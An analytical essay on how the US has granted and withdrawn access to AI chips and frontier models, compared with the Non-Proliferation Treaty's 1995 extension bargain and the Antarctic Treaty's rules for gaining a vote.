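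In July 2026, the United Arab Emirates became the first Arab country to receive A:5 status, an export-regulation category for trusted partners (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). The change allowed its government to obtain sensitive technology, including AI chips and oil and gas equipment, without a licence (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). The relaxation lasted about four months before the bureau introduced a new licence requirement.

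Pax Silica is the closest the administration has come to forming a club. It is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from critical minerals and semiconductors to computing power and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the initiative had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU joined in late June, though France had at first objected.

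The most explicit statement of terms that Brookings cites is a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August. It describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment and rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was probably the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both that organization and Pax Silica. But the draft never names China, and Brookings worries that its wording could also cover a joint project among mid-sized powers, such as the one Abecassis and colleagues propose. The letter is undated, Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send it, and the State Department would not comment, so it is evidence only of what officials were considering. If officials adopted these terms, members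 would give up some of the alternatives that make them less dependent on Washington.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Until June 2026 these disputes were mostly about chips. That month the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two finished models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, sets out the sequence. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government preview models that met a classified threshold before anyone else. A week later the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States".

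Fortune (2026) reported that the US order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) also called it unprecedented.

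The government was concerned that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, might let adversaries use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. The company knew roughly what the complaint was and could dispute it, but foreign organizations that had started using the model, such as a hospital in Lyon or a ministry in Nairobi, were not accused of anything and had no one to raise objections with.

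Commerce ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government measures, and Anthropic's suspension lasted until then. While the order was in force, President Trump said after a G7 meeting that the company was no longer a security threat, and the White House and Anthropic began work on a framework for judging how serious a model's flaws are. These talks may well have led Commerce to end the order. Foreign governments had no formal part in them.

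At the G7 summit in Evian, European leaders met Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of other AI companies. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and that nothing conclusive came of the meeting. Around the same time, the European Commission announced a package on technological sovereignty, and a British industrial group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Plans this large take more than a few days to prepare, so the cut-off did not cause them, but it did strengthen the argument for them.

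The EU joined Pax Silica in the same month. Brookings sees joining as the default for countries without their own framework, even as they grow more suspicious of Washington. Money partly explains this. In July the Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing sites with up to €10 billion of public funding, while five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Japan's Noetra project, which is training models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it remains within reach of American law. When allies have so few alternatives, a leading state risks less by disappointing them, although some of them supply machines and materials that American chipmakers cannot do without.

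Poorer countries may find it easier to get around restrictions on closed models. RUSI expects the restrictions to push them towards open models, which nobody can switch off remotely once a user has a copy. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### The rules since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and the new rule took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it applies even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

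The rule mainly targets remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can rent time on them in another country's data centre. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s at the conversion rate CSIS used for the old quota. Linked sites count together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among them. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social-media users.

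The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. About 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the total is now around 45. Most of the countries that the Diffusion Rule would have capped are not among them.

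The bureau's summary does not mention the United Arab Emirates. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's reading of the regulation published on 1 December, reports that chips going there now need a licence too, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. It also warns that Israeli chip designers will face immediate disruption unless they already hold approved status, because a company based in Israel cannot qualify as an "authorized" designer.

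Officials will judge applications for the five named countries case by case, based on how effective the destination's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the bureau on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. This is a rough form of jurisdictional certification, with one leading state as the certifier. Malaysia knows what it has to improve, but not what standard it must meet or how many chips it would get for meeting it. The Diffusion Rule had offered it about 50,000 H100s with a presumption of approval. That quota would also have constrained Malaysia, because the projections CSIS used had its data-centre capacity growing from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027.

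American-owned companies in these five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American-owned competitor in Malaysia does not.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The bureau also asserts in the rule's preamble that an older control had always covered data centres whose main remote user was a restricted company, and it advises firms that read the control more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable. If they stand, a company that followed the published text as most people understood it could have broken the law.

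Fewer published rules now govern access to models. The November rule deleted the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. That leaves the executive order with its classified threshold, the developers' own schemes for choosing trusted users, and the example set by the June directive.

### What an excluded state could count on

| Measure | Published test | Notice | Reasons | How it could change |
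|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Detailed for operators; none for joining the 18 allies | 120 days | Published at length | By a new rule; no quotas set after 2027 |
| Rescission, May 2025 | None | None | A press release | Replacement promised without a date |
| Model directive, June 2026 | None | None | Brief; Anthropic says it got no detailed support | Commerce ended it after 18 days |
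| Licensing rule, November 2026 | Strength of export controls and cooperation, case by case | Three days; 90 for existing data centres | Published | The Commerce Secretary can add countries |

None of these measures provided a way to appeal decisions to anyone outside the US government. The Diffusion Rule offered the best terms on paper, but nobody ever received a chip under its quotas.

The American case for discretion starts with the risk that chips will be diverted to China, a concern supported by Epoch AI's estimates of the scale of smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent computing abroad without smuggling chips. CSIS reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Discretion also makes evasion harder, because companies can plan around fixed rules. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access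 to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the bureau kept the power to impose a licence simply by informing a company that a shipment is too risky. Some security risks are also urgent. If a newly released model helps attackers break into computer networks, waiting 120 days would defeat the purpose of restricting access to it.

Discretion over access also gives Washington leverage. Gibson Dunn reads the Diffusion Rule as an attempt to use the American lead in computing power to draw other countries into a closely monitored system. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export regime. A state with a firm entitlement to access would have less reason to keep giving Washington what it wants, so officials have an incentive never to grant one.

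Excluded states complain that access on these terms is worth little because it can be withdrawn overnight. In the earlier invented example, the licence was worth 100 and the sacrifice was 40. Suppose the licence is worth 10 a year for ten years, and each year the leading state has a one-in-four chance of withdrawing it for good. The expected value falls to about 28, so the state should refuse to sign even if it is certain to receive the licence on time. It gains from signing only if the yearly risk is below about 18%. A short interruption does far less damage. Eighteen days without a model is about 5% of a year's use, though on 12 June nobody outside the government could have known that the interruption would last only 18 days.

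The risk of diversion justifies some of the current controls better than others. The limit on remote computing for Chinese customers is numerical, applies everywhere and depends on what a data centre does, so an honest operator can comply. The country licences, however, burden honest and dishonest buyers alike. Urgency justifies cutting off access to models without warning, but it is a weaker reason for withholding a written explanation afterwards. A government can hold strong powers under published rules, as the EU does. RUSI points out that Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act allow the EU's AI Office to demand information from developers and evaluate their models.

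Companies have offered their own protections against suspension. Microsoft, in commitments that RUSI cites, promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend service there. Microsoft has lawyers and legal standing in the United States, but customers would depend on it to bring the case, which American judges would decide under American law. Washington could offer more, with little risk to its security, by making any emergency suspension lapse after, say, 30 days unless the government published its reasons and renewed the order. The June directive lasted 18 days, so it would have fallen within that limit.

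## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a closed list and a disarmament pledge

Foreign governments never agreed to the American rules on AI, so Washington broke no treaty when it changed them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) shows what can happen when excluded states get written promises. It entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, may keep nuclear weapons. The rest renounced them, and the treaty contains no procedure for any of them to join the five later. The two main promises they received in return were help with peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on the five giving up their own weapons.

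### A test with a date in the past

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This criterion is objective, since anyone can check it and no official has any discretion. China and France joined only in 1992, but they joined as nuclear-weapon states because both had tested before the cut-off. But governments signed the treaty in July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no other state could do anything to qualify.

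The parties have held to the cutoff date. India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, but the 2000 review conference declared that they did not have the status of nuclear-weapon states. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), which reprints the conference documents, also contains the rule that newcomers may join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. In 2010 the parties added that North Korea could not have nuclear-weapon status "in any case". States that gave up weapons also joined as non-nuclear-weapon states. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent away the Soviet warheads left on their territory, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs.

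Moving the date would take an amendment, which under Article VIII(2) needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Any one of the five can therefore keep the list closed. An amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, which protects ordinary members in a way that the AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues does not.

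A decent argument for closing the list is that admitting any state that could show a working bomb would have rewarded governments for building one. A licensing regime for frontier AI would have the same problem if it admitted states based on the models they had already trained. It could avoid this by testing states' safeguards instead. The NPT's drafters did not have that option because they wanted fewer nuclear-armed states rather than safer ones.

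### What the others were promised

Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but it specifies no quantity, price or supplier. The matching restriction in Article III(2) is much firmer. It forbids parties to supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. Sellers know when they must refuse, but nothing obliges a particular seller to sell. Belfield's and Trager's certificates for AI have the same gap.

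In 1995 Iran complained that a limited group of states controlled the rules on nuclear exports, and asked that all interested parties help write them. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps poorer members use nuclear science in medicine, farming and energy, has a better record. The 2010 conference noted that the programme's funding had reached 94% of the expected level by the end of 2009. A nuclear fuel bank later added a physical reserve to the assurances about reactor fuel.

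The treaty's most precisely worded promise, Article V, turned out to be worthless. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release gas. The article promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of such explosions without discrimination, at the lowest possible charge and with no research costs included. No such service ever operated, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits the explosions. An excluded state that negotiates for one specific AI product could also end up with a worthless promise, especially since AI products go out of date much faster.

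Article VI contains the disarmament pledge. "Each of the Parties" undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article sets no warhead numbers or deadline, and it names no body to decide whether a party has complied.

The only date that put pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states was in Article X(2). Twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, a conference would decide by a majority of the parties whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The conference could not choose immediate expiry. At most, a dissatisfied majority could grant one short extension and let the treaty lapse when it ended.

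### The renewal of 1995

The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995. According to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995), the treaty had 178 members, of which 175 attended, so a majority of members was 90. If 90 governments had insisted on a short extension, the five nuclear-weapon states would have had to defend their record again before the treaty could continue.

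There were not enough votes for that. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists three rival proposals. Canada submitted one for indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, already a majority, and eight more joined later. Indonesia and 13 others proposed extending the treaty by rolling 25-year periods. Mexico submitted a resolution of its own.

The other 67 states could still withhold their agreement. The five and their allies did not want to extend the treaty over the open opposition of a third of its members, which gave the minority bargaining power. France, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the common will to expand "what might have been merely a simple majority". The Acronym Institute reports that Arab states, led by Egypt, made clear that their agreement depended on further commitments about universal membership and Israel's nuclear programme.

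Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, who presided, combined three decisions into a package. On 11 May he announced that a majority clearly supported indefinite extension, asked whether anyone objected, and adopted the decisions together without a vote. The Nuclear Threat Initiative keeps a copy of the texts, *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*.

The first decision strengthened the reviews. Conferences would continue every five years, with a preparatory meeting of ten working days in each of the three years before. The parties would therefore meet in four years out of every five, a schedule Canada's ambassador compared to visiting the dentist. The conferences would also consider future steps as well as past performance.

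The second, the Principles and Objectives, listed measures for carrying out Article VI. Negotiators were to complete a test-ban treaty no later than 1996, and to immediately start negotiating a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in weapons) and conclude it early. The five nuclear-weapon states were to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal. Malaysia's delegate said he and others had asked for specific commitments with dates on each of these subjects, and those states had turned them down.

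The third decision made the treaty permanent. A resolution on the Middle East, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain, followed immediately. It called on all states in the region "without exception" to join the treaty, accept inspections and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. It was a weaker version of a draft by 14 Arab states and did not name Israel, the only country in the region with unsafeguarded facilities. Jordan put its regret about that on the record.

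Delegations disagreed about what the indefinite extension meant. Iran called it a "conditional indefinite extension", because the parties had accepted it without a vote in return for the Principles and the stronger reviews. South Africa, whose diplomacy Canada credited with making the deal possible, thought the parties now had a yardstick for every member's record on disarmament and non-proliferation. Malaysia called permanence a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states, and Nigeria thought it removed the incentive to negotiate disarmament quickly.

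The wording favours Malaysia and Nigeria. The extension decision mentions the other two decisions in its preamble, but its operative sentence contains no condition. It was also legally binding under Article X(2), whereas the Acronym Institute describes the package as politically binding. The non-nuclear states made their whole concession in a single meeting, while the five were to deliver theirs over decades. The invented licence example has the same time inconsistency. Under Indonesia's proposal, the five would have faced another renewal in 2020.

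Many governments gave up this leverage, some of them after coming under pressure. Iran described a major diplomatic effort by the nuclear-weapon states and their allies to win support "by any means possible", and Malaysia and Nigeria thought a free or secret vote would have gone differently. Neither claim is easy to verify. South Africa gave a simpler reason in its speech, which was that a weaker treaty would have endangered the security of countries like itself. The NPT restrains each member's neighbours as well as the member. A threat to let it lapse would have hurt the governments that made the threat, probably more than the five nuclear-weapon states, and everyone at the conference knew it.

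China tested a nuclear weapon four days later. In June France announced up to eight tests, which it said it needed before it could sign a test ban in 1996, and it carried out the first on 5 September. Neither country had broken a rule, because the Principles called only for "utmost restraint" from the nuclear-weapon states until the ban took effect.

### Thirteen steps and an action plan

The 2000 review conference produced the strongest wording so far. Its final document, adopted by consensus, sets out thirteen practical steps for carrying out Article VI. In the sixth, the nuclear-weapon states gave "an unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely. Other steps called for a treaty on fissile material within five years, new limits on American and Russian missiles, irreversible reductions and regular reports.

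The 2005 conference ended without an agreed review. In 2010 the parties reaffirmed the thirteen steps and adopted an action plan in which the five nuclear-weapon states committed to accelerate "concrete progress". The parties asked the five to report in 2014 so that the 2015 conference could take stock, but they set no dates for the reductions themselves.

| Commitment | Conference | Position by mid-2026 |
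|---|---|---|
| Complete a test-ban treaty by 1996 | 1995 | Completed in 1996; not in force, with nine necessary ratifications missing, including those of China, Russia and the United States |
| Ban production of fissile material for weapons | 1995; within five years, 2000 | No treaty; the 2010 plan was still asking for talks to begin |
| Bring the START II treaty into force and preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 2000 | START II never took effect; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
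| Bring New START into force and seek deeper cuts | 2010 | In force from 2011; expired in February 2026 with no successor |
| Binding assurances against nuclear attack | Raised in 1995, 2000 and 2010 | No general treaty |
| Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | 1995 | No zone |

Governments completed the test-ban negotiations on time. That commitment had a near deadline and called for a single treaty, which a forum was already negotiating. Governments missed the five-year target for fissile material, which depended on a negotiating body that could not agree to start work. A deadline therefore helps only if the states making the promise can meet it without the agreement of others.

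The extension bargain later damaged the review conferences. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed meeting on the Middle East zone. A resolution on that zone had helped secure the treaty's permanent extension twenty years earlier. In 2022, some months after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to wording about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its forces occupied. Both accounts come from *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), a report on the next conference for the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group.

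### May 2026

The eleventh review conference closed in New York on 22 May 2026, again without an agreed outcome. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said the process had been meant to leave everyone equally unhappy. He had circulated a first draft unusually early and cut it from 13 pages to 8 to try to reach consensus.

The immediate obstacle was one bracketed sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on it. Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities. Viet never put the draft to the conference, so no state had to block it publicly. An American proposal to adopt the paragraphs on better reviews as a separate decision also failed. Japan supported it, but Russia, China and Iran did not, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear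 disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The earlier cuts matter more for judging the 1995 bargain. The United Nations summary lists what was cut or weakened between the first draft and the last, including the urgency of disarmament, criticism of the five for modernising and enlarging their arsenals, a successor to New START, and the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. The minority believed it had obtained that principle in 1995. China had endorsed it that same day, and Algeria had recorded it as a solemn assurance from the main nuclear powers.

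The last draft weakened even the duty to negotiate. It called on the five to engage in "constructive dialogue", which might "facilitate future arms control discussions". The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) notes that this is less than the treaty has required since 1970. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, accused the five of intimidating non-nuclear states to get this wording. He is a campaigner, but Chatham House, a London policy institute, also reports that the five worked to remove any call to begin negotiations.

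They weakened the reporting duty as well. Elbahtimy's eyewitness account, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), describes how earlier drafts had the five present national reports in open, interactive sessions in every review cycle. The last draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary", probably meaning that civil society would be excluded. Elbahtimy thinks the weaker duty left many of the treaty's usual supporters indifferent to whether the draft passed.

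The three failed conferences each broke down mainly over a regional conflict, and the consensus rule lets a single government block a text that everyone else accepts, so it would be wrong to treat them as three breaches of Article VI. The rule also serves outsiders badly. They can refuse a weak document, but the five nuclear-weapon states lose nothing when they do, because the treaty continues unchanged. UN Geneva's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) notes that sixteen years have passed since a conference last reaffirmed or strengthened the commitments. The next conference is in 2031.

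### Fewer warheads and no limits

The fall in the number of warheads is the best evidence that the five have done something toward disarmament. The world had more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, close to the peak usually dated to 1986, and 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). That is a fall of about 83%. The later figure includes the arsenals of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

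The timing of the cuts suggests that leverage did not produce them. Malaysia's delegate told the 1995 conference that the United States and Russia held 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970, and that the other three nuclear states had gone from 400 to almost 1,200. By his figures, the five had slightly more warheads when the treaty came up for renewal than when it began. The total has fallen by roughly 70% since the non-nuclear states gave up their vote on the treaty's duration. The end of the Cold War explains this better than Article VI does, because Washington and Moscow no longer needed so many weapons and wanted to stop paying for them.

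The decline is also nearly over. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that 9,745 of the 12,187 warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, about 130 more than a year earlier. The remaining 2,442 await dismantling. The world total still falls only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI expects that new warheads will soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled. Disarmament therefore appears to be progressing only if retired warheads are included in the count. Negotiators who write a numerical test into an AI agreement would first have to agree on what to count, because leaders will quote the figure that suits them.

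New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *A Broken Bargain* (2026), from the London think tank BASIC, reports that Russia offered to observe the central limits for one more year and that Washington had not reciprocated. American officials described the expiry as the end of unilateral restraint. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two largest arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating any.

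### Whether the five broke Article VI

Kimball thinks none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. In 2026, Iran's delegate accused the United States, Britain, France and the allies under their nuclear protection of a "manifest violation" for refusing to eliminate the weapons. Lawyers are more divided, mainly over whether the article requires disarmament itself or only an effort toward it.

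The International Court of Justice addressed this in July 1996, in an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons requested by the UN General Assembly. The judges split evenly on part of the main question, which was decided by their president's casting vote. But they unanimously found an obligation to pursue negotiations in good faith, and to conclude them, leading to nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. The opinion is not binding, but the twelfth of the thirteen steps refers to it.

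Christopher Ford, then an American official responsible for non-proliferation diplomacy, set out the narrow reading in a 2007 article, *Debating Disarmament*. He argues that the text obliges parties to pursue negotiations, and that the court added the duty to conclude them. During the original talks, other governments proposed specific disarmament measures, but the superpowers kept these out of the treaty, so Ford thinks it would be odd to interpret the treaty as requiring them. On this view, the thirteen steps are political statements. Ford also stresses that the duty to pursue negotiations falls on every party, including the non-nuclear ones.

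Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, takes the other side in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011). He gives disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use equal legal weight, and argues that the nuclear-weapon states have read the treaty as if non-proliferation came first. He concludes that they have not met their obligation under Article VI.

Ford's reading of the wording is stronger. "Pursue negotiations" is a weaker phrase than "disarm", and the drafters chose it deliberately. But a state that pursues negotiations for more than fifty years without ever intending to finish them would not be acting in good faith. Even under the narrow reading, the record in 2026 is hard to defend. At that year's conference, the American delegation said it had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability. China answered that it had "no interest" in them and that the United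 States was shifting its own responsibility onto others. China and Russia blamed the United States for failing to negotiate a successor to New START. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can claim to be willing and blame another's refusal for the lack of negotiations.

A court with authority over all five could have ruled on these excuses. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. The court can hear a case only if the respondent accepts its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had done so in general terms, but the other six did not consent to be sued. India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so the claims against them relied on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

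On 5 October 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether the respondents had failed to negotiate. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because they could not have known that the country opposed their conduct specifically. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. India and Pakistan won by nine to seven. A parallel claim against the United States in the American courts also failed.

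In February 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, excluding disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have also agreed to be sued. The change was legal, and it made sense for Britain, which had been the only one of the five exposed to such suits. But independent adjudication gives outsiders little protection when each leading state can withdraw from it alone. A frontier licensing treaty would have to make acceptance of the tribunal a condition of holding a licence, with no right to opt out later.

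### Why few states left

If the bargain depended on the disarmament pledge, the nuclear-weapon states' failure to honour it should have made other states less willing to forgo nuclear weapons. Diplomats call this the linkage argument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, repeated it in 2026, telling the nuclear-weapon states it was "simply wrong" to assume that others would keep their side regardless.

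The record does not support the claim that slow disarmament drives states to abandon their pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, in January 2003, and it did not leave over that. Chatham House observes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. BASIC mentions South Korea, Japan and Saudi Arabia as countries that might develop the option of a bomb, but each has a threatening neighbour, which is a more direct motive than slow disarmament under Article VI.

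Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, examined the linkage argument in *International Security* in 2012 and noted that both its supporters and its critics had mostly asserted their case. He separates the ways disarmament might influence other governments. It could change their sense of fairness, strengthen a norm against the weapons, or help officials who favour restraint win arguments at home. It could also backfire if allies that rely on American nuclear protection felt less safe and considered acquiring their own weapons. Knopf thinks a positive effect is plausible, but as one influence among several and seldom the decisive one.

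The evidence for linkage is better on lesser matters, where a government can refuse cooperation with little harm to itself. The IAEA's voluntary additional protocol gives inspectors wider access and helps them look for undeclared activity. By the 2010 conference 102 states were applying it, while 166 had ordinary comprehensive safeguards. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy ruled out new restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Egypt has long tied further commitments to Israel's position. Such governments may have other reasons for avoiding inspectors and cite the broken promise because it is convenient. Either way, the treaty's five nuclear powers lost inspections they wanted.

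Frustration also led 122 states to vote in July 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright for its members and took effect in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the treaty is gaining support, but also that 42 countries are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence and that the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year running. The Monitor's publisher, Norwegian People's Aid, supports the ban.

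The protesters responded to a broken promise by renouncing nuclear weapons a second time. That is honourable and puts some moral pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states, but it also confirmed that the protesters did not want the bomb and would not build one in revenge. In the licence example, the loss a leading state suffers from breaking its word, *R*, is small when the other side has its own reasons to keep the agreement. Excluded states in an AI regime may well behave differently, because many of them want the technology. But a state that accepts a frontier cap mainly because it fears the systems would be in the position of the non-nuclear states in 1995, and could expect similar treatment once its consent was permanent.

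## Antarctica and the European Union: published criteria, decided by existing members

The Antarctic Treaty and the European Union admit newcomers under published criteria, and all existing members must agree that an applicant has met them. By contrast, no state can join the five nuclear-weapon states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whatever it does. The number of states with a vote on Antarctica has grown from 12 to 29, and the EU has grown from six members to 27. Other applicants have waited for years after officials either confirmed that they had followed the guidelines or recommended that membership talks begin.

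### A vote in return for research

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and reserved the continent for peaceful use and science. They became its first Consultative Parties, the members that make decisions at its regular meetings. Any UN member may join the treaty, and 58 countries now belong, but only 29 have a vote, according to *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026). Under Article IX(2), a country that joins later has a vote for as long as it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there". The article gives a scientific station and an expedition as examples, but it does not define "substantial" or specify who decides whether a country's research meets that standard.

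The founders keep their votes even if they do no research. Pannatier (1994), in *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty*, points out that later members can in theory lose theirs. Only East Germany has, because its seat disappeared when Germany reunified.

Poland was the first to claim a vote, in 1977, sixteen years after it joined the Antarctic Treaty. Britain thought the existing members should decide whether to admit an applicant, while the United States thought they should only acknowledge that it had met the condition. Shibata (2024), in *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process*, reports that the American view prevailed, but Walton (2017), in the editorial *Achieving Consultative Party Status*, says that the British view did. Both accounts are defensible. The formal decision acknowledges that the applicant has met the condition,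 but every voting member has to agree to it, so any of them can block it.

Under the procedure adopted that year, an applicant sent its evidence to the US government, the treaty's depositary (the keeper of its official records), which circulated the evidence to the voting members. The country hosting the next regular meeting then had to call a special meeting within 12 months. Poland, which had built a permanent station and approved all the earlier recommendations, got its vote on 29 July 1977.

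### What counted as substantial

For a long time, applicants in practice needed a permanent station. Pannatier reports that joint expeditions with other countries were not enough. But the members considered requests from Brazil and India in 1983, before either had a station, and India gained a vote 24 days after joining the treaty.

That same year the UN General Assembly began an annual debate on Antarctica. Governments in the Non-Aligned Movement attacked the voting group as an unrepresentative club, and Malaysia's ambassador called its powers "exclusive", "total" and "unaccountable". Some critics wanted to replace the treaty with a universal regime like the one for the deep seabed. Pannatier thinks the members admitted two influential developing countries in response to this criticism. He also judges that the first two applicants, Poland and West Germany, did significantly more research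 than later ones such as Brazil, China and Uruguay.

The members therefore applied the test most generously when they risked losing control of the continent by refusing applicants. They admitted 15 states between 1977 and 1990, and have since admitted only Bulgaria, Ukraine and, in 2014, the Czech Republic. The UN debate was already fading in the early 1990s, which fits this explanation, but admissions may also have slowed because many of the countries with serious polar programmes had a vote by then.

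The station requirement was meant to measure research, but it also rewarded construction. Applicants built where access was easiest, mainly in the South Shetland Islands, and crowded the area with stations of doubtful scientific value.

In 1989 the Antarctic Treaty's voting members could not agree on whether to give Ecuador or the Netherlands a vote. Ecuador opened a station five months later and got its vote in November 1990. The Netherlands got its vote on the same day without building a station. Its scientists had worked in Antarctica for years, often on other countries' expeditions, and it planned to rent part of a Polish station. After that, members could judge an applicant on its research record.

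The guidelines for applicants became more detailed over time, but the members never set a threshold for approval. In 1987 they asked for a description of past research and publications, current and planned programmes, and the institutions responsible. The Environmental Protocol, in force since 1998, also requires applicants to have accepted it, which anyone can check. After the members turned down Venezuela in 2016, they reviewed the criteria and adopted new guidelines in 2017. These give weight to results such as peer-reviewed papers. Shibata contrasts this with the treaty's emphasis on research carried out in Antarctica.

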